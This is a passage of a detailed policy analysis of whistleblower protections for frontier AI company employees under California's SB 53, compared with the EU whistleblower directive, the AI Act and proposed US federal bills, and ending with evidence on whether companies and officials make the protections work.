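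The company does not have to share the report with an officer or director whom the employee accuses of wrongdoing, though the other officers and directors still receive it. This exception does not forbid the company from showing the report to the accused person.

These deadlines are too slow for a release in three weeks. The first monthly update could arrive after the model is public, and the directors might not see the report for almost three months. SB 53 does not require the company to delay a release while it investigates, or to finish investigating by any date, so the company could truthfully tell her every month that it was still investigating. The schedule suits slower problems better. If employees keep complaining about weak security for model weights, for example, managers cannot lawfully keep those complaints from the board for a year.

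SB 53 does not define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI points out that a company might put the process in the hands of its in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the whistleblower. It might also choose an executive who could become the subject of a report. A court might well reject the second arrangement, but the employee must decide whether to trust the process long before a court considers it.

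### Anonymity in a small team

If only four people saw the pathogen results, a report that quotes the results must have come from one of them, however secure the software is. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if they open the process only to covered employees. It also notes that SB 53 does not explicitly stop them from trying. Opening the process to all staff would help when many people know about a problem, but it would do little for the evaluator. She could leave out the details that identify her, but then the company could more easily dismiss the report as vague.

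The company might also wrongly guess who gave the warning. Section 1102.5 protects someone whom an employer suspects of reporting a violation, but the equivalent ban in SB 53 covers retaliation against an employee "for disclosing" information and does not mention suspicion. If the company fires one of the evaluator's three colleagues by mistake, he may have no claim under SB 53 because he disclosed nothing. Section 1102.5 would probably not help him either, since the warning was about a danger that broke no law. Legislators could close this gap by adding section 1102.5's protection for suspected reporters to SB 53.

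### The Attorney General and federal authorities

SB 53 does not require employees to report internally first, so the evaluator could go straight to an official. Luskin objects that the law is unclear about whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. The ambiguity probably matters little, because the US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway.

The term "federal authority" is less clear, because SB 53 neither defines it nor names any agencies. Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI both doubt that it clearly includes members of Congress. Luskin contrasts this with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which expressly protects disclosures to them. An employee who wrote to her senator about the pathogen results might not be protected, a risk she could avoid by writing to the Attorney General instead.

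Both also criticise the lack of confidentiality for employees who report outside the company. The institute writes that the external channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. This slightly overstates the problem, because SB 53 allows covered employees to use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline for warnings about catastrophic risk, and the hotline's confidentiality rule, in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, should protect them too. But that rule applies to calls, so it may not cover an email or letter. It also lasts only for the initial review and does not bind a federal agency.

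### The Office of Emergency Services

Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. Large developers must also send it summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The office's web page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where companies and members of the public can submit reports confidentially.

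An employee who wants to report a dangerous model could easily find this portal and wrongly assume it was meant for her. SB 53 does not protect a warning sent there about a danger that breaks no law, because OES is not on the list of recipients. Section 1102.5 protects reports to any government agency, including OES, but only if they concern a violation of law. The evaluator could therefore safely tell OES that her company had concealed a critical safety incident, but not that it was about to release a model that might cause one.

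The table shows whom the two statutes protect, depending on the recipient and the kind of warning.

| Recipient | Catastrophic danger that breaks no law | Violation of SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Covered employees | All employees |
| Federal agency | Covered employees | All employees |
| OES | Nobody | All employees |
| Manager with authority over the employee | Covered employees | All employees |
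| Colleague with authority to investigate | Covered employees, if the colleague is also covered | All employees |
| Reporter or the public | Nobody | Nobody |

Leaving OES off the list seems hard to justify. The California Legislature trusted it with the companies' confidential risk assessments and let it forward covered employees' reports to other parts of government. Adding it as a recipient would expose few extra secrets and protect employees who made the understandable mistake of reporting to it.

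The split also makes it harder to check what a company tells the state. Suppose the company's summary to OES describes the model as low-risk, while the evaluator's warning to the Attorney General includes test results that suggest otherwise. An official would learn most by comparing the two. SB 53 allows but does not require the Attorney General to send the warning to "appropriate state agencies", presumably including OES. OES must restrict access to the company's summary to personnel with a specific need to know. The Institute for Law & AI therefore urges the two offices to work closely and recruit people who can evaluate such material.

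### What officials can do with a warning

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports that companies send it, but does not require the Attorney General to acknowledge, investigate or answer an employee's warning. The Attorney General must refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority, which may not exist if the reported conduct is dangerous but legal.

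In early 2026, the Institute for Law & AI found that none of the possible recipients of a warning had clear power to stop a danger that broke no law. The Attorney General had no clear mandate to intervene without a violation, OES had no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority had established jurisdiction over such risks. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million from a large frontier developer that breaks specified rules in SB 53, but releasing a dangerous model does not in itself break those rules.

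The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that under SB 1047, which would have banned unreasonably risky releases, the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order against the developer. SB 53 kept the employee's right to warn the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, but dropped the ban that would have given the Attorney General grounds to act on such a warning.

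A warning can still be useful. A large frontier developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results when it releases a model. If the company leaves out the pathogen tests, the evaluator's report could show that the summary is incomplete or misleading, and the Attorney General could then sue. The Attorney General may also forward the report to the governor, the Legislature or the federal government, after strongly considering any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But with three weeks left, much depends on whether an official understands the report and decides to pursue it. Bullock and Arnold proposed a dedicated hotline or office with this problem in mind.

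### Public records and yearly reports

SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so a journalist or a competitor cannot use that law to obtain them. The Legislature argued that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. The exemption also covers critical safety incident reports submitted to OES, but it does not mention reports of violations that other employees send to the Attorney General. If an accountant reported a concealed incident to the Attorney General, that report would be exempt from the public records law only if another exemption applied.

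The public may learn a little from yearly reports. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about covered employees' warnings. SB 53 does not expressly require the Attorney General to publish it. The Assembly committee's analysis described OES producing public summaries of both incident and whistleblower reports, but the enacted text makes the Attorney General responsible for the whistleblower report.

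The yearly report only has to cover warnings the Attorney General has reviewed, and SB 53 does not require it to explain what happened to them. It can also leave out warnings from employees the law does not cover, even though they make up most of the workforce on a narrow reading of the law. Because the Attorney General must protect employees' confidentiality, the report may not be able to reveal much more than the number of people who sent warnings if there were only two that year.

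### Deadlines in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, which sets minimum standards for whistleblower laws in the member states, gives recipients much clearer duties. A company with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. The company must acknowledge a report within seven days, assign an impartial person or department to follow it up, and tell the whistleblower within a further three months what it has done or plans to do.

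National authorities must also acknowledge reports within seven days, unless the whistleblower asks them not to or a reply could expose her. They then have three months to respond, or six in justified cases. An authority that cannot deal with a report must pass it securely to one that can and tell the whistleblower. Staff who handle reports must have specific training.

The directive allows only authorised staff to learn a whistleblower's identity without her explicit consent, unless the law requires disclosure for an investigation or court case. Member states must penalise people who break this rule. Authorities may use trade secrets in a report only as far as needed to follow it up.

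| | SB 53 | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging a report | No deadline | Seven days |
| Responding | Monthly updates from large developers; no deadline for the Attorney General | Three months; up to six for authorities in justified cases |
| Anonymous reports | Large developers must accept them | Each member state decides |
| Confidential identity | Hotline calls, during the initial review | All reports, with limited legal exceptions |
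| Dangers that break no law | Protected if catastrophic | Generally not protected |
| Going public | Not protected | Protected under certain conditions |

California does better than the directive in two respects. Its monthly updates are more frequent than the directive requires, and it protects some warnings about lawful conduct. The directive protects only warnings about "breaches", though it defines these to include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule and breaches that are very likely to happen.

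### The AI Office's own channel

Article 87 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the directive to people who report infringements of the act. Pingen (2026) explains in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* that the protection against retaliation did not automatically cover such reports until 2 August 2026. Before then, whistleblowers had to rely mainly on confidentiality, unless their report also fell under an area the directive already covered, such as product safety.

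The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers of AI providers can use it. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which they can submit documents, track a report's progress and answer questions without giving their names. This lets officials clarify anonymous reports, which they otherwise cannot easily do.

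According to Pingen, the AI Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it can handle the case. It gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The directive gives employees who report to an EU body, such as the AI Office, the same protection as those who report to a national authority.

The AI Office can also act on what it learns. The European Commission began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including from biological weapons and loss of control. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, the office can demand documents, test a model, require a company to reduce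 a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A separate law postponed the act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not delay these powers.

If the evaluator worked in Paris and her company was about to release the model in Europe without adequate safeguards, she could report a likely breach of the AI Act. The directive's narrower scope is therefore less of a drawback, because a danger that is lawful in California might be a violation in France. She could still lack protection at an earlier stage, because the AI Act, in the text published by ETO AGORA, does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. SB 53 covers dangers from development as well as release.

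SB 53 would not protect a California employee for warning the EU's AI Office about a danger that breaks no law, because the office is neither California's Attorney General nor a US federal authority. She may still be able to use the office's reporting tool. It is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, and its description does not limit them to Europe.

### The dispute over going public

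SB 53 does not protect an employee who takes a warning to the public, even if the danger is imminent or the Attorney General never replies. The right to warn letter had asked for such protection as a last resort. The EU directive provides it in three situations:

- The whistleblower has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time limit.
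- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, as in an emergency or where the damage could be irreversible.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, or that reporting to one would risk retaliation. An example is an authority that is colluding with the company.

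These rules partly answer a question the letter left open: how to tell when a process has failed. Under the directive, three months of silence from an authority usually counts as failure. If the authority replies but the whistleblower thinks its response is too weak, a court may still have to decide whether the action was "appropriate". An AI employee worried about a model that the company will release in three weeks would probably need to rely on the rule for imminent danger instead of waiting three months. The company could argue that a small chance of a catastrophe at some unknown date is not imminent.

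The case against public disclosure is strongest for technical details that could help someone misuse a model, because nobody can withdraw them once they are online. A mistaken public warning may also damage a company before anyone has checked the evidence, which an official could do privately. The directive limits these harms by protecting a disclosure only if the whistleblower has reasonable grounds to believe it is necessary to reveal the breach. Member states must also penalise people who knowingly publish false information. Within those limits, even a public disclosure that includes trade secrets can be lawful.

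California already gives employees a better way to share sensitive evidence than publishing it. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, but the new section on catastrophic risk does not, so a covered employee appears able to give the Attorney General the full test results. That weakens the argument for letting the employee publish them, but the Attorney General may be unable or unwilling to act. Publicity can succeed where the law offers little help, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements.

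California could protect a more limited public warning. A covered employee who had already told the Attorney General, and had received no answer by a short deadline, could state publicly that she had reported a serious danger, name the model and describe the type of harm. She would have to leave out the test methods and anything else that could help someone misuse the model. The company might still suffer unfairly if she were wrong, but the deadline would give officials a reason to read her report and a chance to correct her before she went public.

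## Deterring retaliation and voiding agreements that silence employees

An employee whose report qualifies for protection can still lose her job. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and it lets them sue on favourable terms if the company punishes them for reporting. But it leaves California's $10,000 civil penalty for retaliation unchanged, so the threat of an employee's lawsuit is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

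### Confidentiality agreements

Under section 1107.1, as reproduced by FindLaw, a frontier developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. A company can violate the section by putting such a clause in an employment contract, even if no one has tried to report anything.

The section also bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making the reports of illegal conduct that section 1102.5 protects. Section 1102.5, also on FindLaw, mentions rules, regulations and policies but not contracts. An accountant who is not a covered employee would therefore have to argue that such a clause in her contract amounts to a company policy. That argument should be easy to make if every employee signs the same clause, but harder if she negotiated her own settlement.

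Most confidentiality agreements remain lawful. A developer can still forbid staff from giving training methods to a competitor or test results to a reporter. A clause that bans disclosing confidential information "to anyone" would break the law because it would also bar reports to the Attorney General, but the developer could fix it by adding an exception for protected reports.

Section 232.5 of the Labor Code separately bars employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the section does not allow employees to disclose proprietary information or trade secrets without the employer's consent. An engineer could probably tell a reporter that her safety team works 80-hour weeks, but not what the team's unpublished tests found.

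The ban on retaliation should cover the firing of a single employee, because the same section explains how to prove that a company took a prohibited action against an employee. But the ban is oddly worded. Read literally, it forbids a "rule, regulation, policy, or contract" that retaliates against an employee, and a company might argue that firing one person is none of these.

### Exit agreements, equity and former employees

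SB 53 prohibits non-disparagement agreements that stop a covered employee from warning the Attorney General, but a company can still ask her never to criticise it in public. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements already had an exception for reports to government agencies. OpenAI could probably have complied with SB 53 by widening that exception somewhat and keeping the rest, so the law would have done little for Kokotajlo, who wanted to be free to speak publicly.

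SB 53 does not mention equity, but its ban on retaliation covers more than dismissal. If a company cancelled a covered employee's vested shares because she had written to the Attorney General, a court would probably treat that as retaliation. The law would not protect her if the company cancelled them because she had talked to a newspaper, though she might have a claim for breach of contract.

A company could also let a whistleblower keep her shares but exclude her from the next sale it organises. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees often depend on these sales to turn their shares into cash. She could claim retaliation, but she would have to show that her report contributed to the decision.

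A former employee's protection depends largely on whether she reported before or after leaving. Suppose a safety evaluator reports alarming test results in March, resigns in April and loses her equity in May. She was a covered employee when she made the report, so she has a good argument that the law still protects her. If she instead reported the results in May, after resigning, the company could argue that the law no longer protected her because she was not an employee. She could reply that she was still employed when she signed her exit agreement, and that the company could not lawfully include a clause preventing her from reporting. A court would have to decide whether the ban on such clauses covers reports made after an employee leaves.

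### Proving retaliation

Suppose instead that the evaluator stays at the company and writes to the Attorney General about a model that can help novices make a deadly pathogen. Nineteen days later, the company fires her for copying test files to a personal laptop.

She must first show, by a preponderance of the evidence, that her report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. This means the report more likely than not played some part, even if it was not the main reason. A manager's message complaining about her letter would be strong evidence. The timing would also help her, especially if the company had known about the copied files for months.

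The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired her for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had never made the report. This higher standard roughly means showing that the claim is highly probable. The company might meet it by showing that it had fired the last five people who copied test files. If it had only reprimanded them, it would probably lose, even though she had broken a rule.

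California uses the same approach for claims under section 1102.5. Seyfarth Shaw notes that the state's Supreme Court confirmed this in January 2022, in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes*. An employee therefore does not have to prove that the company's stated reason was a lie, although she might have to under the test that courts use for many discrimination claims. The company can be liable even if it also had a real complaint about her.

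The first step can still be difficult, because the company holds most of the evidence. If the evaluator reported anonymously, she also has to show that her managers knew or guessed it was her. Another California law, SB 497, presumes retaliation if the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected activity, unless the employer proves otherwise. But the text on LegiPlex limits the presumption to activity protected by its own section, and SB 53 does not repeat it, so the evaluator would start her case without it.

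### Court orders before trial

A lawsuit may take years, so SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime, such as one giving her back her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, a lower standard than she must meet at trial. When deciding whether an order is fair, the court must consider whether the company's action would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order, but the company may still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

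A fired AI employee could benefit more from getting her job back quickly than from winning damages later. If she returns before her next shares vest, she may keep equity that a court would find hard to value. An employee whose visa depends on her job might also avoid having to leave the country. But a reinstatement order would not stop the company from releasing the model, and managers who no longer trust her may exclude her from important decisions.

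### What retaliation costs a company

Section 1102.5 caps the penalty at $10,000 per violation. For a large frontier developer, which has annual revenue above $500 million, that is less than 0.002% of a year's revenue. A company that retaliated once against each of ten employees would owe at most $100,000 in these penalties.

The Institute for Law & AI contrasts this with SB 53's cap of $1 million for a large developer's other violations, which is 100 times as much. A large developer could face a far bigger penalty for failing to publish a required report than for firing an employee who reported that failure.

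An employee who reports a danger that involves no violation of law may not receive even the $10,000 penalty. Section 1102.5 provides that penalty for violations "of this section", and section 1107.1 has no civil penalty of its own. The institute treats the $10,000 as the penalty for whistleblower violations in general, but read literally, it applies only if the company also violated section 1102.5.

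The institute suggests that a lawsuit could deter companies more effectively, because the employee could claim damages as well as an injunction. Damages are well established under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 allows a civil action and lets courts award lawyers' fees to successful employees, but it does not list damages. It preserves remedies under other laws, so an employee who reported a danger that broke no law could add a claim that her dismissal violated public policy.

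In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) put the median total pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, based on self-reported data, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. The maximum civil penalty is less than a week of that pay. The table assumes that a company with $500 million in revenue fires an engineer who earns this amount, and that she loses two years' pay.

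| Cost to the company | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty for one violation | $10,000 | 0.002% |
| Two years' lost pay, excluding equity | About $480,000 to $620,000 | About 0.1% |
| Two years' lost pay, including equity | About $1.1 million | About 0.2% |
| SB 53's cap for one other violation | $1 million | 0.2% |

The difference between the second and third rows depends on how a court treats equity. Gitau and his co-authors identify no settled rule. Courts have sometimes allowed employees to recover lost stock options as damages but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a court held that stock options are not wages.

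These figures could be too high for an engineer who quickly finds another job, because courts usually deduct what a dismissed employee earns elsewhere. They exclude both sides' legal costs and the embarrassment of producing internal messages in court, which might worry managers more than the award. A lawsuit could be a serious threat to a start-up that has trained one very large model, but it is a much weaker threat to the richest developers. Gitau and colleagues observe that a $600,000 payout means little to a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation.

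### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, would create a federal right that covers more people and more kinds of danger than SB 53. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the bill with five colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it could protect a contractor who tests a hospital's AI system as well as an engineer at OpenAI.

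These people could report violations of federal law related to AI and security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a company's failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The danger would not have to be catastrophic, so the bill could cover a model that might help someone kill 40 people with a chemical weapon. Including national security would help an employee who warned about an attack on a payment network, which might not threaten anyone's health.

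The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" is the bill's weakest point. Gitau and his co-authors write that no other federal whistleblower law uses it. They argue that an employee would have to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly, while the company could call almost any response appropriate. They somewhat overstate the burden, because the bill protects an employee who reasonably but wrongly believes the company's conduct qualifies.

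The wording causes a clearer problem when an employee reports a danger immediately. Suppose the evaluator finds the pathogen results in the morning and tells her manager before lunch. The company has not had time to respond, so it is hard to say it has failed to. She may have less protection if she reports the results promptly than if she waits until managers have ignored them. Gitau and his co-authors would delete the phrase and protect reports of the danger itself.

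The bill would protect employees who report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, and managers or colleagues with authority to act. It would not protect employees who go to the press. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) defend this limit as a way to protect trade secrets, since an overly broad law might let disgruntled staff hand technical secrets to competitors. They also argue that the bill would burden companies very little, because a company could comply just by not retaliating.

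An employee would first complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could sue in federal court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days. If she won, the company would have to reinstate her, pay twice her lost wages with interest, and cover her other losses and legal costs. For the engineer in the table, double back pay would come to about $2.2 million if it included equity. Under SB 53, an employee can ask a judge for temporary relief without the six-month wait.

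The bill would also make any agreement to give up these rights unenforceable, including one that requires arbitration, a private process that replaces a court case. SB 53 has no rule on arbitration, and California could not easily add one because federal arbitration law generally overrides such state restrictions. A company can therefore keep many disputes with whistleblowers out of public view unless Congress acts.

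The federal bill protects more people for more kinds of disclosure than SB 53 does, which is why OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* calls it superior. But SB 53 has the better rule on contracts. It forbids companies from writing clauses that block protected reports, while the federal bill would only stop companies from enforcing them.

### The defence bill amendment and the Great American AI Act

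In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes a version of this defence bill every year, so the amendment had a better chance of a vote than a separate bill. The original bill, S. 1792, already covers contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens it by covering them.

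The Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the same month, has strong remedies but covers a narrower range of reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal AI law. The summary does not mention warnings about dangers that involve no violation. The draft would create many new rules whose violation employees could report, including a requirement that large frontier developers follow their published frameworks. Licensed outside auditors would judge whether those frameworks are adequate.

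| | SB 53's new section | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected people | Covered employees | Current and former employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
| Danger that breaks no law | Catastrophic risks only | Substantial and specific danger, if the company fails to respond appropriately | Not mentioned in the official summary |
| Back pay | Not specified | Double, with interest | Double, with interest |
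| Lawyers' fees for a successful employee | The court may award them | Required | Required |

For three years, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target AI model development. It would leave generally applicable laws in place, so section 1102.5 should survive. But section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so a company would have a good argument that the federal law overrides it.

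This could be worse than no federal law for the evaluator whose company plans a dangerous but lawful release, because she would lose California's right to warn about a catastrophic risk and gain a federal right that might not cover her warning. A contract tester who discovered that the company had broken its framework would be better off under the federal law, since California does not protect contractors. In December 2025, a coalition letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025) warned that overriding state AI laws would eliminate "three critical protections" for whistleblowers, the first being state safety standards.

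### Gaps in the federal proposals

One reason the Office of Sen. Chris Coons (2025) gave for S. 1792 is that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage people from reporting to the government. Sayidali and her co-authors object that the federal proposals help only after someone has spoken up. An employee who does not know that her agreement is unenforceable may stay silent, and few people want to risk a lawsuit to find out.

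They recommend copying Rule 21F-17 of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rule makes it illegal to impose an agreement that impedes reports to the SEC, even if the agreement silences no one. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53's contract ban follows the same principle, but no one enforcing it can seek a penalty that large.

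S. 1792 may also leave out some outside testers. It defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, which may exclude a researcher whose nonprofit tests a model without payment from the developer. The developer could cut off her access if she reported a problem. Gitau and his co-authors would protect anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to show how much definitions matter. Over 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under that law failed at the Labor Department, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary instead of the listed company.

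Critics also want the bills to mention equity. S. 1792 prohibits retaliation in the terms of "post-employment", which would help a former employee whose company took back her vested shares. It is less clear whether double back pay includes unvested shares. A sentence naming equity would settle this before an employee had to risk her savings.

Gitau and colleagues would go further by adding:

- a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue for each violation;
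- criminal penalties for individuals who deliberately retaliate;
- a presumption of retaliation for 90 days after a report;
- court orders that protect an employee's job during the case;
- temporary permission to stay and work in the United States for employees whose employer retaliates by withdrawing its support for their visa.

The revenue-based penalty would strengthen deterrence the most. The maximum would be $5 million for a company with revenue of $500 million, or 500 times California's civil penalty, and $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. A $50 million penalty would be excessive for a minor act such as an unfair performance review, so much would depend on how the Labor Department used its discretion to impose less than the maximum. The proposal on court orders would add less, because S. 1792 uses the complaint procedure of an aviation law that already lets the department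 order provisional reinstatement.

### Where the federal proposals stand

No federal whistleblower law specifically for AI employees appears to have passed by early December 2026. Bullock and Arnold had thought S. 1792 was as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, because it had bipartisan support and no industry opposition. But BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no action on the bill since the day Grassley introduced it, when it was referred to a Senate committee. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

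The defence bill had moved further through Congress. On 15 October, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the version the full House had passed with one that only the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved. The two chambers still had to agree on a single text, and the Grassley–Coons amendment will have no effect unless that text includes it.

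Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The law firm ArentFox Schiff reported in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* that many observers expected it to fail in committee or in the House. Sayidali et al. still described it as a draft in late August.

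By then, some legislators were working on another bill, the FRONTIER Act. In *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing AI systems. If Congress adopted such rules, section 1102.5 would protect any California employee who reported a breach to a government agency, because the section covers violations of federal law.

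## Checking whether the protections work in practice

SB 53's whistleblower sections took effect on 1 January 2026, so they have been in force for almost a year. A reviewer would want to know whether employees understand their rights, whether they trust their company's reporting channel, whether officials can judge a technical warning, and what happened to anyone who used the law. There is little public evidence on most of these questions, and much of it comes from groups that campaign for stronger protections.

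### Whether employees know their rights

Employers must notify covered employees of their rights, but posting a notice does not show that employees have read it. The most direct attempt to find out what insiders know is a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its five-minute core questionnaire and optional ten-minute extension cover awareness, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it.

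Respondents are anonymous and can skip any question, including the one about their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI asks about details that only an insider is likely to know and looks for conflicting answers. These checks would catch a careless impostor more easily than one who knows the industry well. On the survey page, AIWI also promises "no metadata collection" but says it monitors "metadata on survey completion". An employee afraid of exposure might notice the contradiction and decide not to continue.

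In its 2025 critique of the California report, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) wrote that "extremely low percentages" of insiders trusted the government to act quickly and knowledgeably on a whistleblower's report. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the page for its campaign to make firms publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes an insider who expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider told the group that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI has released general findings and some quotations, but no sample size or percentages, and plans to publish a full report.

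People chose whether to answer the survey, so even a full set of percentages would not show how common these views are. Employees with a grievance have more reason to respond, which would exaggerate distrust, but the most frightened may not respond at all, which would understate it. The answers can't show which effect is larger. The quotations do show that some insiders did not know their company's procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them, which is reason enough for a company to survey a random sample of its own staff.

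A second poll gives figures but is harder to apply to SB 53. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. The question covered concerns about safety, capability or accuracy, so the 82% could include people who let an exaggerated sales claim pass. Staying quiet in a meeting is also different from failing to report a serious danger, and "AI workers" is a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers.

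The reasons people gave are more useful than the 82%. The most common was fear of an industry blacklist (42%), followed by fear of losing equity or vesting (40%). SB 53 bans retaliation by the whistleblower's own employer, so it offers little help if other companies quietly decline to hire her. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired after she protested against the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru, said in a 2023 interview quoted by the San Francisco Public Press that she had been "terrified" she would never get another job in technology.

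### Which companies publish their policies

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to have an internal process for anonymous reports but does not require them to publish the rules. OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy limited to breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages severe risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) reports that four of six major companies still published no policy, or only fragments of one.

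| Company | Public whistleblowing policy, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes |
| Anthropic | Partial: breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Google DeepMind | None or fragments |
| Meta | None or fragments |
| xAI | None or fragments |
| Mistral | None or fragments |

Google might dispute its place in the table. When companies described their own policies for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google said that its code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. A code of conduct can tell employees that they may report a concern, but outsiders need to see the internal policies to judge how the company would investigate it.

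OpenAI has since updated its policy. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* suggested that the change could pressure other companies to follow. It also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Anthropic, however, publicly supported SB 53.

In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign. He would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing their policies.

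Both published policies raised doubts about whether reports would be handled independently. Transformer objected that OpenAI's 2024 channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. Anthropic's policy sends reports of suspected safety policy violations to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of that safety policy (Jared Kaplan in December 2025). Reports about him go to Anthropic's president instead. That rule helps when he is plainly at fault, but less when he approved a decision that the employee thinks was wrong.

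A policy also cannot show how a company treats people who report concerns under it. AIWI asks companies to publish how many reports they receive and resolve, how many are anonymous, and what share of whistleblowers later leave. None of the AI companies it rated had published these figures, although Anthropic had informally shared some information about use of its whistleblowing channel during a review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Publishing such figures isn't unusual. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

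AIWI is right that internal channels matter, but one of its statistics is easy to misread. It notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) involved people who had first reported internally. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, and a company can only punish a report it knows about or suspects, so the figure doesn't show that 95% of internal reports lead to retaliation, or even that reporting internally is much riskier than going to the SEC. Measuring the risk requires knowing how many people reported internally and faced no retaliation.

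### Whether officials can judge a warning

Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, also led *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out SB 53. The study, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and has since joined Anthropic, is a co-author.

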